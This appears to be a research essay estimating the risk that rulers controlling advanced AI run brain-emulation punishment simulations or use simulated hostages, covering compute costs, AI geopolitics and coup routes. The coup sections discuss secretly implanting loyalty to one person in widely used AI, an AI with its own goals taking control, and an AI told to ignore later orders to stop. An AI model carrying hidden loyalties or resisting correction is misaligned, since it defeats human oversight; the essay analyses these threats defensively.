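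Very large simulations can make the field look further ahead than it is. *CerebroSim* (Feng, Lyu and colleagues, September 2026) reported simulating 86 billion neurons and 100 trillion synapses on a supercomputer in Shenzhen. These numbers are about right for a human brain, but the simulation is not a copy of any person's brain, because its wiring came from MRI scans, which show how regions connect but cannot show single synapses. The program also saves memory by regenerating connections when it needs them instead of storing them all. That works for connections nobody measured, but a real person's synapses would presumably have to be stored, because they hold much of what makes her different from other people.

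Forecasts for emulating a human brain vary. *State of Brain Emulation 2025 at a glance* suggests it could be done in about a decade or later, by a project costing $10 billion or more, while the Allen Institute's *How far are we from a human brain simulation* estimates "a few decades". Costs could fall quickly. In *Building Brains on a Computer*, Schons cites a 2023 estimate of $7–21 billion for human checking alone of the wiring map of one mouse brain. Zanichelli and colleagues describe a newer AI system that reportedly makes such checking 84 times faster.

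*Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition*, a 2026 post, estimates that even very advanced AI would need roughly a year to produce a human emulation, or about six months if nearly everything worked the first time, because chemistry and microscopes limit the speed. The author expects such AI to arrive before emulation. The estimate is rough, and the author wrote the post with help from an AI, which produced most of the appendices.

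Making a copy that remains recognisable as a particular person would be harder than running an emulation of a human-like brain. Scientists understand how a neuron responds within a second much better than how its connections change over days. Drugs and small genetic differences can alter those changes enough to affect personality, so small mistakes in an emulation might do the same. The post's author thinks the result could be "effectively drunk or insane". An avenger who wanted his enemy to understand why he was being punished might end up with a copy that couldn't understand.

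### How many prisoners a computer could hold

How many minds a computer could run depends mostly on how much biological detail a mind needs. Sandberg and Bostrom's *Whole Brain Emulation* (2008) gave a range of 10^15 to 10^30 operations a second for one human brain, and Zanichelli and colleagues still call the requirement "radically uncertain".

When Zanichelli and colleagues wrote, xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, was planning a Colossus cluster of roughly 200,000 chips, each capable of about 10^15 operations a second. Together the chips could do about 2 × 10^20 operations a second.

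| Operations a second for one mind | Minds the cluster could run at normal speed |
|---|---|
| 10^15 | 200,000 |
| 10^18 | 200 |
| 1.4 × 10^19 | 14 |
| 10^22 | None, or one at a fiftieth of normal speed |

The first row uses Joseph Carlsmith's 2020 central estimate of the computing power needed to match the brain's cognitive work, which is different from copying a particular brain. The cluster might therefore hold 200,000 invented offenders as clever as people, but that is no reason to think it could hold as many copies of real dissidents. The third row is based on a moderately detailed model of the brain's cells, which Zanichelli and colleagues say may still leave out too much.

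The table also overstates the cluster's capacity, because 10^15 is each chip's peak speed on the kind of arithmetic that AI uses. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition* says brain simulations cannot use the circuits that reach that speed, and puts the useful figure at 6.7 × 10^13. At that rate, the whole cluster could not quite run one mind of the third kind. Software could recover much of the loss by skipping synapses that are silent at a given moment, and memory would then be the main limit.

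Allowing for this, the author estimates that each emulation would need 10,000 to 40,000 chips, so the cluster would hold 5 to 20. That may still be optimistic. By the post's figures, the state of the synapses takes up 3 to 5 petabytes and each chip holds 80 gigabytes, so each emulation would need 37,500 to 62,500 chips. The cluster would then hold only three to five emulations, unless someone finds a way to compress the data.

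If simulating one prisoner took 20,000 chips at $2 an hour each, it would cost $40,000 an hour, or about $350 million a year. If it took only one chip, it would cost about $17,500 a year. The post uses a forecast that the world will have the equivalent of 40 million such chips at the end of 2026, enough to run 2,000 emulations at 20,000 chips each. Even if a regime had the scans, it could not come close to running enough emulations on today's hardware to make punishment simulations an s-risk. That would require either minds that need far fewer chips or far more computing power than now exists.

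### What simulation would add to a prison

Death need not end a simulated prisoner's sentence, because a regime could save him as a file and restart him after any accident. A technician who pitied him could delete him for good only if she could reach every backup.

Escape would also be different for a simulated prisoner, who would have no body to smuggle out and would see only what the software showed him. A rescuer could carry a copy of his file out of the building more easily than he could free a living person. He could then give that copy a better life, but the original would stay where it was.

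The largest difference from physical imprisonment is that a state could copy its prisoners. With one good scan of a person, it could hold as many prisoners as its computers could run, however few enemies it had caught.

Running the simulation faster would probably add less than people expect, though stories about simulated prisons often fit centuries into an afternoon. In the model behind the $350 million figure, every chip must finish simulating a tenth of a millisecond before any can begin the next step. At five times normal speed, each step has to finish within 20 microseconds. Ten times normal speed is impossible in this model, because each step would have to finish within 10 microseconds and the calculations alone take about 11. A thousand-year sentence would therefore take at least 200 years and cost about $70 billion at current prices. Simpler minds or different hardware could be much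 faster, but no one knows by how much.

The prisoner would also need to form lasting memories, and Zanichelli and colleagues' computing estimates leave out the slow changes that let a brain do this. Without them, a mind might suffer, but it could not look back on a long punishment or dread the rest of it. Running it for a thousand years would be more like repeating the same few minutes. A mind that could learn would present the avenger with a different problem, because after a century of punishment it might have little in common with the man who committed the offence.

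Once the simulation was running, obedient software could do the guards' work, so the regime would not have to find people willing to do it.

### The order and the people who could stop it

No ruler is known to have asked for a conscious simulation of his enemy, but many have given orders that were just as cruel. Rather than order each punishment himself, a ruler could write a law that sends everyone who meets some definition of treason into the simulation, and leave his AI to apply it. The AI would then add prisoners without anyone making another decision, and could continue after the ruler had lost interest.

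Present AI systems follow many instructions and refuse some others, but none could run a brain-emulation project by itself. A future AI might do most of the research, but a great deal of physical work would remain. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition* roughly estimates that scanning one human brain in a year would take 16,000 microscopes and 1,000 to 2,000 laboratory workers, after tests on at least one mouse. Robots could replace the workers if somebody built enough of them.

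Until then, a regime would need few people or none to run the punishment, but it would need the cooperation of thousands to build it. Some of them would work out what it was for, and they could leak the plans or spoil the samples. Other governments might notice an order for thousands of specialised microscopes. The project would be much easier to stop at this stage than afterwards, when an inspector might see only a data centre whose owner said it was used for weather forecasting.

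Sotala and Gloor argue that a superintelligent AI could prevent almost any kind of suffering if it became a singleton, the world's single highest decision-maker. If the AI belonged to the avenger, the same power would protect a punishment simulation. If there were several independent powers, at least one might object and be strong enough to intervene.

### Simulated hostages

A regime could also build simulations to coerce people who are still free. It might tell a dissident that it will torment a copy of her, or of her children, unless she stops writing. The threat could work even as a bluff, as Nazi threats against soldiers' families sometimes did.

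A regime that kept a backup of a simulated hostage could carry out its threat and then make it again, whereas a kidnapper who kills a living hostage has nothing left to bargain with.

For most dissidents, though, the regime would have a simpler method. If a journalist has fled but her parents are still at home, the police can arrest them. If the whole family has left, the regime has no brain to scan and can only build a simulation from records, which she might dismiss as a stranger or a puppet. The threat of simulation would thus be weakest against the people who are hardest to threaten in other ways. This would change if people began having their brains scanned for their own reasons, perhaps to survive a fatal illness, because a regime could steal the files from abroad.

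Once she has refused, the ruler gets nothing from her by carrying out the threat. He benefits only if later opponents take him more seriously. Suppose the punishment costs him *c* and the resulting reputation gains him *g* from each of *n* later opponents. Carrying out the threat is worthwhile only if *ng* is greater than *c*. If punishing one hostage for a year costs $350 million and *g* is $50 million, he needs at least eight later opponents. If it costs $17,500, one is enough. Lower simulation costs would therefore make such threats more believable.

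An unrivalled ruler with an obedient AI has almost nothing to gain from a reputation. The AI can find the dissident and block whatever she writes, and he can take anything that anyone else has. With *g* close to zero, even $17,500 would be a waste. He might still punish her copy in revenge because he hated her.

Among rivals, *g* can stay high for a long time. For example, two states might have AI systems that defend them so well that neither can conquer the other. If one wants a province that the other holds but cannot take it by force, it has a reason to threaten captured citizens or copies of them. If the other government cares about suffering in general, threatening invented minds would work too. Sotala and Gloor mention that a civilisation might create suffering on purpose to extort those who want to reduce it. Such threats would be useless against a government that did not care, so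 a compassionate government would be the easier target.

A threatened government could protect itself by never giving in. If its rival were sure of this, it would spend money and gain nothing by carrying out its threats. But the rival might not be sure, and might torment some simulated hostages to find out. The government also could not easily tell whether the hostages felt anything. If it paid only when it had evidence that they were conscious, its rival would have a reason to stop bluffing and make conscious ones.

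The danger also depends on when human emulation arrives. If it arrives a year or more after very advanced AI, a ruler who used that AI to defeat everyone within a few months would have no rivals left by the time he could make a simulated hostage. The danger is greater if several hostile powers keep advanced AI for many years.

A threat could also outlast the rivalry that prompted it. Threats are more believable when the person making them cannot take them back, so a ruler might tell his AI to punish the hostages if his demand was refused and to ignore any later order to stop. If the rival state then collapsed, the AI would still have these instructions even though there was nobody left to frighten.

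## How likely such rulers are to control advanced AI

A ruler can give orders like these only if he controls a very capable AI. The most capable systems now belong to a few American companies, and North Korea, which holds whole families in prison camps, has nothing comparable. That could change if an existing autocracy caught up, if the leader of a country with advanced AI became a dictator, or if a small group used AI to take power.

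### Who has advanced AI now

Most of the figures available in late 2026 come from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the industry. The table combines estimates from its *Geopolitics of AI* with its comparisons of model capabilities. Anyone can download an open-weight model, because its developer has published it, while a closed model stays on its owner's computers.

| Measure | In front | Behind |
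|---|---|---|
| AI computing power acquired since 2022 | United States, 72% of the world's | China, about 10% |
| Large data centres | SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee | Huawei's site at Horinger in Inner Mongolia, with 7% of its computing power |
| AI computing power produced in 2026 | Nvidia | Huawei, less than 4% of Nvidia's |
| Most capable models since 2023 | All American | Chinese models, seven months behind on average |
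| Most capable models since January 2026 | Closed models | Open-weight models, four months behind on average |

China's share of the world's computing power is hard to measure because some of its chips are smuggled in. Epoch AI estimated that Chinese companies owned just over 5% of the world total at the end of 2025, not counting smuggled chips. It separately estimated that the equivalent of between 290,000 and 1.6 million Nvidia H100 chips had been smuggled into China. The middle estimate of 660,000 would be about a third of China's total computing power.

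China is much closer to America in models than in chips. Its developers have perhaps a seventh of America's computing power, but they have stayed between four and fourteen months behind, according to Epoch AI. They can presumably learn from what the leading developers publish and release. An estimate based only on chips would therefore overstate how long an autocracy would take to match a given American model.

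Iran, North Korea and Afghanistan, the clearly fanatical states, are in a much weaker position, with about 0.5% of world output between them. *Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism* puts North Korea's economy at $30 billion a year and its spending on the armed forces and nuclear weapons at about a quarter of that. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* estimates that the Horinger data centre cost $6.4 billion. A year of North Korea's military budget would buy roughly one Horinger, if a supplier would sell it the chips. North Korea would still have less than a tenth of the computing power of Colossus 2.

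### An autocracy that builds, steals or downloads it

China is the only autocracy close to building the most advanced AI by itself. *Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism* describes its government as authoritarian but pragmatic, and notes that it lacks the religious beliefs that might inspire the worst punishments. This is reassuring if the main danger is righteous regimes, but less so if it is cruel leaders, because a one-party state that is pragmatic under one leader may not be under the next. The essay also points out that an authoritarian state can become totalitarian fairly easily, since it already has the machinery for central control.

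China's main difficulty is making enough chips, especially enough of the fast memory they need. Without foreign memory, Huawei's output could fall to around 1% of Nvidia's by 2028. Epoch AI calculates that even if Huawei smuggled in usable memory equal to ten times its domestic supply that year, its output would reach only about 11% of Nvidia's.

A ruler who obtained a stolen model would avoid most of the cost of development. A trained model is a file of numbers, called weights, and anyone who copies them can run the model on their own machines. Buhler includes the case of a criminal who steals a model from a leading laboratory for ordinary reasons and then sells it to any interested buyer, so a vengeful ruler might need only money and a contact.

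But a stolen model goes out of date. If a Chinese laboratory is seven months behind and steals the best American model, it gains about seven months. After that it has to steal again or improve the model with far fewer chips than its American rival. One theft could still be decisive if it happened just as AI became able to do most AI research, because the thief could use the stolen model to develop better ones, provided he had the chips to run it.

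Downloading an open model is legal and requires no espionage. The four-month lag in the table may understate how far open models trail closed ones. *How far behind are open models?* compares the two on 17 tests and finds that open models trail by four to six months on public tests but eight to ten months on private ones. Developers can prepare for a public test, so the private results are probably more informative. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* gives a lag of six to seven months for cyberattack skills.

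How much a lead of a few months matters depends on how fast AI is improving. If the front-runner's systems could secure a permanent advantage within eight weeks, a rival four months behind would be too late. But if this took ten years, every government with enough chips would have similar systems for most of that time.

A ruler who relies on open models cannot expect to conquer other countries with them, because his neighbours can download the same ones. He could still use them against his own population, which has no army. Open models are therefore a fairly good way to keep permanent control of a country such as Turkmenistan, but a poor way to gain control of the world. They might also help with theft, since AI that is good at finding security flaws is useful to attackers as well as defenders.

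### A leader who turns an AI power into an autocracy

The United States leads in AI, so a would-be dictator there would not have to catch up with other countries. In *Tom Davidson on how AI-enabled coups could allow a tiny group* (Wiblin, 2025), Davidson, a researcher at Forethought, describes one such threat, in which an elected leader uses AI to dismantle checks and balances.

Such a leader would begin with lawful authority over the police, the army and the civil service. He could replace staff with AI systems one office at a time and justify each replacement as a way to save money. Officials can delay an illegal order, ask for it in writing or tell a newspaper about it, and each replacement would leave fewer people able to do so. Most of the old staff might be gone before he gave an order they would have refused.

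He would also need control of the AI. Buhler's breakdown of the people who could direct a laboratory's AI with authority includes officials with coercive power over the laboratory. There are few companies to coerce. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. Their money and lawyers could help them resist a president better than many small companies could, but if they gave in, few other companies would be left to refuse.

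Established democracies have more ways to stop such a ruler than autocracies do. A leader has to overcome the courts, the legislature and the public's expectation that it can vote him out. *Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism* describes this as much harder than tightening control of an existing autocracy. It also notes that indices of democracy have declined since about 2004, and that voters can shift quickly to extremist parties. In Germany, the Nazis and Communists together won 13% of the vote in 1928 and 56% by 1933.

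The 0.5% estimate reflects the small share of the world that clearly fanatical authoritarian governments hold today. It would be useless as a forecast if a country with most of the world's AI elected a vengeful or malevolent leader. Fanatical movements can also rise quickly, as less than 25 years passed between the founding of the Nazi party and the Holocaust.

### A small group that seizes power

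Davidson's other two threats are military coups, in which plotters use AI to turn a country's existing forces against its government, and what he calls self-built hard power, in which a private group builds its own AI-controlled forces. A company that made both AI models and robots would be better placed to build such forces than any private army has been.

AI could also make conspiracies smaller. A general planning a coup has to sound out other officers, and any of them might report him. Someone who secretly built loyalty to himself into a widely used AI would not have to recruit the officers who later relied on it. If the army, the police and the tax office all used versions of the same model, one hidden instruction could affect all of them.

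History suggests that fanatics are good at taking power by force, as Lenin, Mao and the leaders of the Iranian Revolution did. Hitler tried and failed in 1923, then took office legally and destroyed democracy from within. These men needed devoted followers who would risk death, but an AI-enabled coup might need few followers and little bloodshed. *Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism* accepts that this would widen the range of people who might attempt a coup, and that fanatics and malevolent people might be only somewhat more likely than others to do so. An executive who seized power because he thought his rivals would be worse could be a bad ruler without wanting anybody to suffer.

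The plotter would also have to trust his AI completely when he was least able to check it. He could hardly ask a large human staff to watch it for signs of disloyalty, since he was using AI to keep such people out of the plot. If the AI had goals of its own, he might give it control of the country. His grudges would then matter little, though the outcome could still be terrible. This risk might deter cautious plotters, so that only reckless ones would make the attempt.

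Today's fanatical regimes look unlikely to dominate the world by any of these routes. Someone seeking global control would have a better chance starting in the United States or perhaps China, and wouldn't have to be a fanatic or a known sadist at first. It is more plausible that existing autocracies would keep lasting control of a small part of the world.

### What could make control permanent

Dictatorships have mostly ended because the ruler died, his own men removed him, the public rose up or a foreign army invaded. AI might prevent each of these, though invasion seems the hardest to prevent.

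Even before AI, public revolt was failing against the harshest regimes. Stalin and Mao ruled until they died, foreign invasions ended Nazi Germany and the Khmer Rouge, and the governments of North Korea and Iran have held power since 1948 and 1979. Peaceful protest has brought down many milder governments. AI surveillance might therefore make the biggest difference in ordinary autocracies, by giving them the control that once required an exceptionally brutal state. Human informers report only what they happen to hear, and someone has to read their reports, whereas an AI could read every message in the country and notice when people who had never met before began meeting regularly.

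An army of AI-controlled weapons would remove the risk that troops refuse to fire on a crowd. The danger of a coup would then come from people who could change the software, because they could take command of the army. A dictator who did not write the software himself would have to trust someone who understood it, or trust the AI to guard itself against everyone but him.

Death limits how long a ruler can enforce his wishes. The pharaoh Akhenaten tried to make Egyptians worship the Aten alone, attacked the names of rival gods and put up monuments that he meant to last forever. But he had no way to make his heirs keep to his wishes, and after he died, the old worship gradually returned and many of his monuments came down. A ruler kept alive by better medicine, or succeeded by an emulation of himself, could go on enforcing his wishes. He might not even need to survive if he left an AI with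 a detailed record of what he wanted and the power to enforce it. The AI could keep several copies of the record and repair any that changed.

A prisoner in a simulation might be better off under an immortal ruler than a dead one. A living ruler has time to get bored, forgive, or be persuaded to relent, while a dead ruler's written instructions stay the same unless he allowed the AI to change them.

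All this is conjecture about machines that nobody has built. Holden Karnofsky has argued that advanced AI could lead to societies that stay stable for billions of years, but in *Weak point in “most important century”* he calls this one of the weakest points in his case. He describes his main discussion of it as "pretty hand-wavy" and says no in-depth technical report supports it. Even an exact record of a regime's laws may not be enough to keep it stable. A law against "traitors" written in 2040 would need interpreting in 2400, when the country it protected might no longer exist, and small differences in interpretation could add up.

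Outsiders could still end such a regime by force, but they may decide that a war would be too destructive. They have done so with North Korea, which can threaten enormous damage despite its tiny economy. Small states could hold out against much larger ones if future technology favours defenders more generally, or if distances between colonies in space make invasion impractical. *Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism* adds that people who doubt whether digital minds can suffer will be less willing to intervene to protect them.

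### The case that fanatics fall behind

The present balance of power is one reason for hope. Liberal democracies produce roughly 75% of world output and belong to the strongest alliances. Fanatics struggle to keep allies because they tend to regard each other as enemies of the truth. Hitler and Stalin, for example, cooperated for less than two years before Hitler invaded the Soviet Union.

Dogma also leads to serious mistakes. Germany's nuclear programme suffered partly because Nazis dismissed relativity and quantum mechanics as "Jewish physics", and many of the physicists they drove out went to work for their enemies. Talented people still prefer open societies. More than 70% of Chinese students who earn science and engineering doctorates in the United States stay there afterwards. An AI trained to agree with scripture or the party might also do worse research, because it would have to reach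 approved conclusions.

These disadvantages all take time to have an effect. Dogmatic regimes will probably have fallen further behind if advanced AI arrives in thirty years, but they might only need to steal it if it arrives in three.

Such rulers are not always dogmatic about everything. Nazi Germany built the V-2 rocket and the Soviet Union built nuclear weapons, partly by letting some engineers work without ideological interference and, in the Soviet case, partly by stealing designs. A fanatic's AI might similarly learn to profess the doctrine to its owner while reasoning normally about everything else. Even a poor regime can build advanced weapons if it spends its money on them while its people go hungry, as North Korea has.

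The argument that fanatics fall behind is convincing for Iran, North Korea and Afghanistan. It is much weaker for a fanatic who takes over a leading country, because he would inherit its scientists and data centres and might not need long to use them.

### Why a small share could be enough

A fanatical government could be dangerous without defeating all its rivals. The forecasting site Metaculus gave a 74% probability that the world would still have several independent powers after the arrival of transformative AI, meaning AI that changes society about as much as the industrial revolution did. *Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism* considers this possibility and warns that even 1% of the accessible universe in fanatical hands could contain suffering on an astronomical scale.

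If fanatics would spend the same fraction of their resources on punishment however much they owned, a 10% chance that they permanently hold 1% of all resources leads to the same expected number of victims as a 0.1% chance that they permanently hold everything. Holding a small share seems much more likely than holding everything, so small permanent holdings could account for most of the danger.

North Korea's small share of the world's computing power is less reassuring if the total keeps growing, because a small share can then become a large amount. Epoch AI finds that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. If that continued for five years, a buyer who always took 0.5% of sales would then get about half as much computing power each quarter as the whole world buys now. Nobody knows whether the growth will last that long, and export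 controls could keep such a buyer well below 0.5%.

A ruler who controls only a small share of resources has some disadvantages in running punishment simulations. He has to spend more on defence against rivals, and he may want to trade with people who object to the simulations. Those people could offer him something in exchange for shutting the simulations down. However, he might then find that he can demand more by building larger ones, which is the hostage problem again.

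### What security, chip limits and checks on coups would change

Security at AI companies mostly protects against theft. This matters even when the thief has no interest in politics, because the thief may sell the stolen AI to someone who does. Security does not restrain a company's owner or a government that already has lawful access.

Limits on chips make it harder both to build advanced AI and to benefit from stealing it, since a stolen model is not much use without hardware to run it on. Export policy can quickly change how many chips a country has. The Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, calculates that if the United States exported three million of Nvidia's H200 chips to China in 2026, China would gain more AI computing power than it could produce for itself until 2028 or 2029 at the earliest. The smuggling estimates show that some chips get past the controls, but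 a country that has to smuggle a third of its chips is still worse off than one that can buy them legally.

Chip limits help keep most of the world's AI in the United States, where an American autocrat or a group of plotters could take control of it without having to build it. Supporters of the limits seldom mention this risk in this context. Strict limits will appeal to people who most fear a Chinese dictator, but those who fear an American one might prefer that other democracies had more chips of their own.

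Safeguards against coups address this second problem. A company could require several people to approve any change to a model's basic instructions, let outsiders check its models for secret loyalties, and train them to refuse to help anyone take power illegally. A government could buy AI for its army and its police from different suppliers. These measures would not stop a leader who had already removed the people who enforce them, so they have to be in place early. Reducing political polarisation would also help, because voters who see the other party as an existential threat may let their own leader do almost anything to keep it out of power.

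Blocking the routes to power that attract the worst people would reduce the chance of a ruler who wants suffering for its own sake by a larger proportion than it reduces the chance of dictatorship. As an invented example, suppose there is an 8% chance that an established government gains lasting control, and 2% of rulers who gain it this way want suffering. Suppose there is also a 2% chance that a violent group gains control, and 20% of leaders who gain it that way want suffering. The chance of a ruler who wants suffering is then 0.16% by the first route and 0.40% by the second, or 0.56% in total. Preventing every violent seizure would reduce the total chance of lasting control by a fifth, from 10% to 8%, but it would reduce the chance of a ruler who wants suffering by about 70%. This effect depends on violent contests selecting for cruelty, which nobody has shown for sadism.

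### An illustrative calculation

Four things have to be true for a ruler with lasting power to run a punishment simulation with a real victim. The table gives each a low and a high value. These values are illustrative and unmeasured. The 3% and 10% in the second row match the earlier guesses about Putin and about an all-powerful ruler.

| Condition | Low | High | High divided by low |
|---|---|---|---|
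| One ruler or small group gains lasting control of advanced AI | 5% | 30% | 6 |
| The controller wants suffering for its own sake | 3% | 10% | 3.3 |
| The wish persists and the controller acts on it | 10% | 50% | 5 |
| The simulated minds can suffer | 20% | 80% | 4 |
| All four | 0.003% | 1.2% | 400 |

The low estimate is about one chance in 33,000 and the high estimate about one in 83. Neither requires an extreme opinion. The two differ by at most sixfold on any single row, but these differences multiply to about 400-fold (6 × 3.3 × 5 × 4). Even if everybody agreed on the chance of lasting control, the final estimates would still differ 67-fold.

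For people who are unsure between the columns, the answer depends on whether they think errors in different rows are linked, so the midpoint of the range is not always right. Someone who thinks the low and high values are equally likely on every row, independently of the other rows, multiplies the averages of 17.5%, 6.5%, 30% and 50% and gets 0.17%. Someone who thinks either the whole low column or the whole high column is right, with equal probability, averages the two columns' results and gets 0.6%. That is more than three times as high, although both people hold the same opinion about each row taken separately.

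The events are also connected, so multiplying the percentages is correct only if each one is estimated on the assumption that the conditions above it have been met. The 3% guess was about Putin, who has not won lasting control of advanced AI, and the kind of person who does might be crueller. If the right figure for the eventual winner were 30%, the low answer would rise tenfold to 0.03%. A person who wants suffering for its own sake is also more likely to keep wanting it than someone driven by ordinary hatred. And a sadist who cares whether the pain is real would choose software that can feel it, if any can, so the last condition is more likely once the earlier ones hold.

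Some factors make punishment simulations less likely. A reckless plotter who loses control to his own AI cannot use it to punish anyone. A sadist should also be less likely to build such simulations if software probably cannot suffer. The patience needed to win and keep power for decades may be more common in people who do not waste effort on cruelty.

The table also leaves out several ways to get the same result. It assumes a single controller, but a world permanently divided among five rulers would have five chances to include a bad one, though each would have fewer resources. Both guesses in the second row covered only a taste for cruelty, so including sincere believers would raise them. The table also omits private sadists and AI systems that torment hostages. The high answer of 1.2% is the chance that at least one such simulation exists, whether the ruler holds one prisoner or 10^19.
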